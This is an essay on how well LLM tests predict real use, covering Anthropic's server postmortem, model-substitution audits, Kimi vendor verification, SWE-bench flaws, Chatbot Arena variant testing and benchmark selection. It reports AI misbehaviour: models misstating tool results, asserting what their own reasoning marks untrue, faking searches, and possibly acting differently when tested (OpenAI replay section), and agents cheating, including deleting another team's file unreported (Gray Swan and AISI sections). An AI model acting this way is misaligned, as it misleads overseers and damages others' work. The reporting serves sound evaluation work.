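Anthropic could inspect its own prompt, but a business that rents a model cannot inspect the provider's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, shows how hard faults on those servers can be to detect, even for the provider.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of requests, so even if every one of them had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server,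 so the error affected some people much more than the average user.

In late August, a faulty setting put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. Another change exposed a compiler fault that sometimes made the model ignore the most likely next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden that fault, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

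Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary releases. The evaluations missed the decline in Claude's quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's server change. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

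Customers can run checks too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested one token and the probabilities the model gave its most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared each day's average with the previous day's and flagged only very large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

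At GPT-4.1's prices, this method costs about 14 cents a year for each service, compared with $146 or more for the two alternatives the researchers tested. It works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace did. It also can't show whether a change made answers better or worse, or whether the provider changed the model or only its hardware. Of four providers the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The shop could rerun its own regression test when it gets such an alert.

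Many companies host the same open-weight model, and some run it badly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to test for this. It sends 4,000 requests to each host, then checks whether the model calls tools in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service and whether each call has the required format. These are some of the results for one Kimi K2 model on 15 November 2025.

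| Host | Tool calls | Share in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% |

Nebius also scored 50.6% for calling tools at the right times. Moonshot's own service averaged 84% in the company's repeated tests, and Moonshot set 80% as the minimum for hosts.

The test has led to repairs, including those described in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. When an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the model made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. vLLM had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its answer, garbled some earlier messages and rejected tool calls with slightly unusual labels. After Moonshot corrected the template that turns a conversation into the model's input, valid calls rose to 1,007. Many of the remaining errors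 were calls to tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's service uses extra software to prevent such calls.

Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard, so it has an interest in the results. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the test as a way to choose a provider, and in the same newsletter promotes Moonshot's service as a "major performance boost". A host that calls tools on different occasions than Moonshot's service does is not necessarily wrong, but a malformed call is more clearly an error. Buyers can run the comparison themselves with EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

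In April 2026, Moonshot released a broader version that also tests images, long answers and whether hosts apply the right settings. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, misused settings had caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it is better suited to choosing a host than to daily monitoring.

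A host might also save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies describe a way to detect this from the text alone. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and gives each response a score:

score = (how surprising the response is − how surprising the model's own responses usually are) / their usual spread

Honest hosts use different settings, which shift all the scores together. The method adjusts for that shift, then counts the responses that still score above 3. Too many such responses suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

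An audit takes 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, plus a few minutes on a graphics chip. Across 26 apparently honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced 10% of responses with another model's, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But it detected nothing under ordinary user settings when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, as served by its developer. The researchers created these mixtures themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often hosts cheat. The method also requires the model's weights, so it can't check Claude or GPT models.

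### Routine testing and adequate coverage

OpenAI and Anthropic both evaluated their systems routinely, and could stop a release based on the results. Even so, the faults stayed live for between four days and more than a month. A firm that tests every change may still have no test for the fault that occurs, so a buyer or regulator has to judge what the tests cover separately from whether the firm runs them routinely.

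Running the same tests more times would not have helped in several of these cases. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the conditions that triggered the idle-session bug. Anthropic also made the wrong decision when it lowered the reasoning effort, even though it had the right measurement. More sensitive tests might have helped detect the routing error, which at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

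Firms also tend to add tests for their most recent fault. In September 2025, Anthropic aimed its remedies at the servers that run its models. The faults of spring 2026 were in the software around the models, and the company's evaluations again did not reproduce them at first.

User reports filled some of these gaps, but they are unreliable too. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation of complaints that Codex had got worse. The team moved all staff to the public set-up and sorted through more than 100 reports a day. It found no single large cause, but it did find smaller ones, including weaker results on some older hardware and a bug that made answers switch language in under 0.25% of sessions. More people were also using Codex, with more complicated set-ups, which could produce more complaints even if Codex had not got worse.

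The team compared every version since 0.40 and saw no regression. But according to the user johnzfitch in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a fault shipped in version 0.43 on 1 October and remained until johnzfitch reported its cause the following January. Few of the shop's customers would go to that trouble, and most would probably just shop elsewhere.

These cases can't show how often monitoring fails, because firms rarely publish a postmortem about a fault that their tests caught. A firm can get some idea of its own coverage by putting old faults back into a test copy of the product and counting how many its tests detect. Anthropic did this by running its automated code reviewer on the change that caused the idle-session bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. If the shop tested its gate on ten past faults and the gate caught three, it would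 be inadequate even if it ran every night. Catching all ten would still not show how well the gate handles faults that nobody has found yet.

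## How well test results predict performance in use

The gate blocked the shop's shorter prompt because it passed fewer stored tasks. This was the right decision only if passing fewer stored tasks also means helping fewer customers. Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts performance in real use. A firm can measure it by comparing, for each past release, the change in the offline score with the change in a real outcome that followed.

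### Six releases in hindsight

Suppose the shop has changed its agent six times. Each time, it ran the offline test and then, whatever the score, an A/B test with 10,000 conversations for each version. The A/B test measures the share of cases resolved. A case counts as resolved if the customer didn't need a member of staff and didn't return with the same problem within a week. If staff check the agent's replies before customers see them, the shop could count their corrections instead. The figures in the table are invented.

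| Release | Change in offline score (points) | Change in cases resolved (points) | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New product documents | +4.0 | +1.5 | Yes |
| 2. Friendlier tone | +3.0 | −1.0 | No |
| 3. New model | +5.0 | +2.0 | Yes |
| 4. Shorter replies | −1.5 | +0.5 | No |
| 5. Clearer refund rules | +2.5 | +0.8 | Yes |
| 6. Cheaper model | −3.0 | −1.2 | Yes |

The test result matched the outcome four times out of six. At 20,000 conversations a month, shipping the friendlier tone because of its test score would leave 200 more cases unresolved each month. If each one costs $6 of staff time, that is $1,200 a month until somebody notices. Blocking the shorter replies would leave 100 more cases unresolved, at a cost of $600 a month.

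Four out of six is weaker than it sounds. A coin would do at least as well about a third of the time. Four of the six releases also helped customers, so somebody who assumed that every new version was better would have been right just as often. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives the same warning about AI tools that predict the winners of A/B tests on web pages. Published collections of such tests contain mostly wins for the changed page, so a tool that always picks the changed page scores about 75% to 85%. (The paper's authors sell such a tool themselves.)

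Counting resolved cases is more useful. If the releases' effects add up, shipping all six would resolve 520 more cases a month, and shipping only the four with higher test scores would resolve 660 more. Using the test would therefore add 140 resolved cases a month, because the bad release it stopped would have lost more cases than the good release it blocked would have gained.

The A/B tests are noisy too. If the agent resolves about 80% of cases, each measured change has a standard error of nearly 0.6 percentage points. Only releases 1, 3 and 6 changed the outcome by more than twice that. The test result correctly predicted all three, and its two misses were on releases with smaller changes, so they could be due to chance.

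### How many past releases it takes

Six releases are far too few to settle the question. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), of Spotify, works out what a firm would need before it could skip some A/B tests. Firms usually check whether a test's grader agrees with people about individual replies, but Schultzberg points out that this doesn't show whether the firm can skip an A/B test. The grader can be right about every reply even if changes in its score don't predict whether customers come back.

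Noise makes a real relationship look weaker. In Schultzberg's example, also a support agent, the true changes in test score explain 60% of the variation in the true changes in outcome. But only 80% of the variation in the measured test changes is real, and only 50% of the variation in the measured outcomes. The firm would therefore see

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

and might wrongly give up on the test. If it knows how noisy each measurement is, it can subtract the noise and recover a figure near 0.6, though a judge that is harsher on one version adds an error that this doesn't remove.

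Schultzberg then derives a rule under which a change ships if its test score rises by at least 2.94 points, stops if the score falls by at least 3.02, and otherwise goes to an A/B test. This limits the chance that a shipped change doesn't benefit customers to at most 10%. Even with a relationship this strong and exactly known, about 80% of changes still need an A/B test.

A real firm has to estimate the relationship between test results and performance in use from its own past releases. Schultzberg simulated this with a stricter limit of 5%. The resulting rule broke the limit in 20% of simulated histories with 100 past releases, and in 6% of those with 400. The past releases also have to be comparable with the next one. Schultzberg constructed two kinds of change for which the test predicts nothing, yet when a firm pools them, the test seems to explain 81% of the variation. A firm that pools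 prompt edits with model changes could overestimate how well its test predicts performance in the same way. Few firms have 100 comparable releases, each with its own A/B test, so most will have only a rough estimate of their test's predictive validity.

### Code that passes the tests

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark grades code changes by running tests. Maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, also care whether the code is readable and fits the project's standards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared these two ways of judging code.

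In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes. METR checked one attempt per task by hand for faults in function, testing, documentation, formatting and general quality.

In the second comparison, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore rescaled the results so that 68% counted as 100%. Even so, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the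 rescaling, the gap is 35 points.

The size of the gap is less certain than these figures make it look. With only 47 human-written changes in the sample, their true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim the models are incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

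This gap varied between models, which matters more than a constant gap would when a gate compares two versions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the number of changes that maintainers would accept barely rose, mostly because Opus 4's additional working code fell short on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. A team that chose between these models on test scores could easily have ended up with no more acceptable changes, or with fewer.

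### Product changes tested both ways

Schultzberg also tried the three-way rule on real data from 183 headline experiments at the media site Upworthy. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After the correction for noise, the ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. Under the rule, a headline would have shipped without an A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to a test. Better measurement would not have helped much, because the judge rated clarity, and readers may click on a headline because it leaves something out.

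*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a much better result for a system that proposes strategies for A/B tests. A separate model scored the strategies offline. Its overall scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the online results, and its scores for correctness alone had a correlation of 0.74. The overall scores therefore explained only about 45% of the variation in the online results (0.67 squared).

A new AI model can score higher than its predecessor on a test and still do worse in use. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a new model for Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The model scored 82.3% on a test of completing several lines of code, up from the previous model's 75.9%. In an A/B test, users given the new model kept about 12% less of the suggested code after five minutes and dismissed about 12% more suggestions.

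The offline test and the comparison in the product had different baselines, which may explain why their results disagreed. Microsoft's offline test compared the new model only with its predecessor. In the product, that predecessor worked alongside a second model that specialised in completing code, and the new model had to replace both. It could well be better than its predecessor alone but worse than the pair. An offline test of the pair might have predicted the drop in retained code. After Microsoft changed how the editor displays suggestions, the drop shrank to about 2%, which could be chance.

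### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned about this problem before language models were in wide use. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual measure for such a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

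Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they used, the model flagged only 33% of the stays with sepsis, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

Part of the difference came from Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called the definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The first model also used antibiotics as an input, so it may sometimes have flagged sepsis that a doctor already suspected and had begun to treat.

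Epic replied, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it gives fewer false alarms. That is true, but it would also catch fewer than 33% of sepsis cases, and it wouldn't improve the model's AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Later studies found that the Epic sepsis model's performance depended heavily on the hospital. In one study, its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals, and Patel and colleagues put the average across three studies at 0.65. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

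Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records, and reported 0.83 to 0.86. This time, later testing supported the developer's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. All four had adjusted the model first, so the result doesn't show how it performs without that adjustment.

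Even an accurate overall figure left out much of what a hospital needs to know. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. The researchers also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The study wasn't designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

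In August 2025, four years after the first outside study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original model, according to Epic.

### Forecasts from replayed conversations

A company with plenty of traffic can make its offline test resemble real use by replaying old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader measures how often the new model misbehaves in these replies, and OpenAI uses that rate as its forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model. Replaying real conversations also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, which matters because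 models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

The researchers finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
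| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are very accurate. The last is off by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction, and Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method.

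For disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, they compared the predicted and actual direction of change in its rate over three releases. Replay was right 20 times out of 27, against 16 for OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before. Replay was right 12 times out of 13 when the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 8 times out of 14 for smaller changes, which is little better than chance.

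An even simpler forecast is that nothing will change. Replay was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no more accurate overall. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed most. A firm that already knows its current failure rate therefore gains little from replay when a release changes little.

The worst errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the live product, and less from changes in users' habits. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are the hardest part to match. If the shop replayed last month's refund requests, many of those orders would already have been refunded, and an untested agent with access to the live payment tool could pay customers twice. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools, with access to the original results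 and a copy of the files as they were at the time. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, the simulation raised the share of wrong picks from 11.6% to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Realistic runs are promising, but they don't yet show that the forecasts for agents are accurate.

OpenAI has an interest in the result because it built the models, the graders and the forecasts. A separate problem is that the same grader produced both the predicted and the observed rates. If the grader fails to detect some kind of lie, the two rates can match even though both are too low.

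Outsiders can try a version of this method without OpenAI's data by replaying public chats. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. As with any random sample, neither source helps much in predicting very rare failures.

### What a weak predictor is good for

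A test may catch a severe failure even if a two-point gain on it doesn't predict any improvement for customers. Suppose an engineer misspells the name of the refund tool, and the agent's success rate falls from 80% to 20%. If the shop tests each version on 20 tasks and blocks any that passes fewer than ten, it will block the broken version 99.7% of the time and the working version less than 0.1% of the time.

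A failed test can also be more informative than a passed one. METR's maintainers reviewed some of the code that failed the SWE-bench tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. The sample is small, but it suggests a team could safely let those tests reject code automatically, as long as a person reads whatever passes.

The shop could use its own test in the same way, to stop clear failures, and send every other version to an A/B test. This is slower than shipping every version with a high score, but it keeps adding results to the table of past releases. If high scorers skipped the A/B test, the shop would no longer learn how they performed in use, and it could lose 200 cases a month to another friendlier tone without the loss appearing in its records. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random sample of those high scorers anyway.

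## How published scores serve buyers and sellers

The shop has to choose a model before it can build and test a support agent. It can't test every model on the market, so it starts with published scores from developers' launch pages, public leaderboards and independent testers. The publishers of these scores also decide which results to leave out.

### How a score reaches a launch page

A developer first chooses which benchmarks to show. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opened with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, gave the new model 61 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, the same as its predecessor. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Vals AI, another independent tester, also found no major advance, although the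 model invented facts less often. These results can all be true, because a developer with dozens of scores can put the best three at the top. A shop that wants a model to handle refunds politely learns little from its score on research mathematics.

Sellers also choose which settings, tasks and rivals to report. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.3% on Agents' Last Exam, against 72.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The footnotes and chart add some context, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 极客公园. Astra scored 78.3% at an effort setting called XHigh and 77.6% at the Max setting. OpenAI left nine tasks out of the comparison because Fable 5.2 had used a fallback model on them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% at almost the same cost per task, but OpenAI included it only in the chart, not in the text. Someone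 who read only the text would see a lead of 5.5 points, although the closest rival was 0.9 points behind.

Leaving out the nine tasks may have been fair. The omission helped Anthropic if the fallback model did worse on them than Fable 5.2 would have. Readers would need the results for those tasks to know.

The harness and the number of attempts can matter more than any of this. Changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 9.5 points. A seller can also truthfully advertise the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts, which can be much higher than its score on a typical attempt.

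### Picking the best of several variants

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each of which would solve 80% of a 500-task benchmark on average. Measured scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which Bjarnason and colleagues found to be typical for agents. The developer tests each variant once and publishes the best score.

| Variants tested | Expected best score |
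|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 80.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% |
| 10 | 82.3% |
| 27 | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% |

None of these scores is false, but whichever variant the developer picks would average 80% in new tests.

Real variants differ, so picking the best score also tends to find a better model. The share of the gain that is real is

real share = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

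If the variants' true quality varies as much as the noise in their scores, half of the gain from picking the top scorer is real. The top scorer of ten variants would then score about 83.3%, but its true score would be about 81.6%. A developer can remove the exaggeration by testing the chosen variant again and publishing only the second result.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes between pairs of models into a score for each model. On the usual scale for such ratings,

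chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

so a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on about two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some developers tested many unnamed variants in private and did not have to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs.

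They also tried the practice themselves by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operators, whose company is now called Arena, disputed much of this. They pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. They said that any developer could test several variants, under a policy public since March 2024, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work. They estimated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

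Arena is right that chance could explain the difference between the two copies' scores. With margins of about 20 points either way, identical models would score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. But a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from this kind of luck. With the same margins, the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 20 points by chance.

Arena is also right to distrust the paper's simulation. The selection effect is real, but the simulation is poor evidence of its size. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The gain depends on how widely the variants' scores vary, and the two figures imply very different spreads, of about 65 and 27 points.

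Another dispute is mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share for open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights at another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Developers also receive users' questions and votes from the contests their models take part in, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total. To measure the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with increasing amounts of it. The model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Arena replied that the result doesn't show the same gain in human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge. Still, the result shows that a developer can train for this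 style of test, and the model improved little on other tasks.

In the best-known case, Meta advertised a high Arena rank for Llama 4 Maverick at its launch in April 2025, but Willison notes that the ranked model was not the one Meta released. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation and mentioned this in small print. TechCrunch reported that the released version came 32nd when Arena added it a few days later. Testing many variants could have helped Meta find the one people liked best, but Meta did not give its customers that version.

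Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena made the weaker promise to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It also promised to mark retired models clearly, and it issued a revised LMArena policy on 27 May 2025. New votes correct the exaggeration, but a developer who tests exactly ten variants avoids the label. If the score also includes 2,000 votes from before release, about half of the exaggeration remains when the label comes off.

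The leaderboard's business has changed more than its rules. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, traces the leaderboard to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They turned it into a company in 2025, raised $100 million that May and began selling evaluations to AI developers in September. In January 2026 the company announced that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. That doesn't show that it favours them, but it would lose more than a university project would if a large developer left.

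### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

A developer can report every result honestly and still mislead buyers if the benchmark is bad. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when experts reviewed 1,699 software-repair problems and kept 500. OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

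OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of the 138 audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task doesn't mention, so correct solutions fail | 35.5% |
| Tests check extra functions that the task doesn't describe | 18.8% |
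| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function with a particular name that the task never gave, so an engineer could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model had trouble with them. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If those 82 were impossible, no score could legitimately exceed about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Because the audit started from failures, it also couldn't measure how often the tests pass bad code. METR's maintainers found that problem when they rejected about half of the changes that passed.

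The second fault is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test problems or answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six points on the benchmark. In one problem, the tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details for some problems. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. These examples show that the models had seen some of the problems, but they don't measure how much of any model's score came from memorization.

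OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Software agents and a researcher found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers found them in 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because their tests were too weak or because it guessed an unstated requirement.

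OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which coding benchmarks people trust. But it published details of the faulty problems, which others can check, and admitted that its own replacement was bad. Buyers who chose a model by its SWE-bench score before then had no such warning.

### What independent scoreboards add

Independent testers run many developers' models under the same rules and report results that a seller might prefer to leave out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better coding. On the same day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had not improved on the Artificial Analysis coding index and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had lost three points. Sol's loss came from a 14-point drop on questions about existing code, where it left out key facts more often than its predecessor.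 A firm that wants an agent to explain its old software should care about that drop, even if another coding test shows a gain.

The same report gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, up from 50% for the previous version, according to 极客公园. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. The measure is

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

so it doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the other 40. It gives about 24 wrong answers. A second model knows only 40 and guesses on 40% of the other 60, which also makes 24. The second has a much better hallucination rate but is no safer, and it is less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra did know more than most, since only Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of the questions correctly.

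The 59% is a reason for the shop to test what its agent does when a customer asks about a warranty that isn't in the documents. The shop can't predict the result from that figure, because it can use its prompt to instruct the agent to say it doesn't know and hand the customer over to staff.

Independent testers also try to stop developers from training for their tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40%. It also compared 86 models' results on the public and private questions in its test of factual knowledge and found them almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have done better on those, so this is good evidence that they mostly hadn't.

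However, frequent changes to the index make its scores harder to compare. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day, Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests and changed the weights, and GPT-6 Astra was four points ahead. By November, its score was 57 on a newer edition of the index, down from 61. A buyer who compared September's 61 with GPT-6.2 Astra's 62 would see a one-point gain, but the gain within the same edition was five points. Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes, such as a test that had become too easy, but buyers should compare only scores from the same edition.

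A model's overall score also depends on the tests and weights that Artificial Analysis chose. Artificial Analysis's November coding results for OpenAI's models came from OpenAI's own Codex harness at maximum effort. A buyer who uses another harness and a lower effort setting may find that the models rank differently.

The firm sells subscriptions to businesses and private benchmarking to AI companies, its founders told the Latent Space podcast. It has also launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks. Its unflattering results for OpenAI suggest that it is willing to criticise large developers, but buyers can't see its private benchmarking.

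### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, with private test items. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

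GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score

0.2 / 25 = 0.8%

The gap between 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% therefore means little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. A firm would be wise to test Gemini 3.8 Flash before letting it work unsupervised.

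Even a large gap may not carry over to other tasks. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested earlier models on hacking tasks, with 475 runs each. It found cheating in 12.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Both rates are far higher than those Gray Swan found for the companies' newer models. The models may have improved, or hacking tasks may lead to more cheating.

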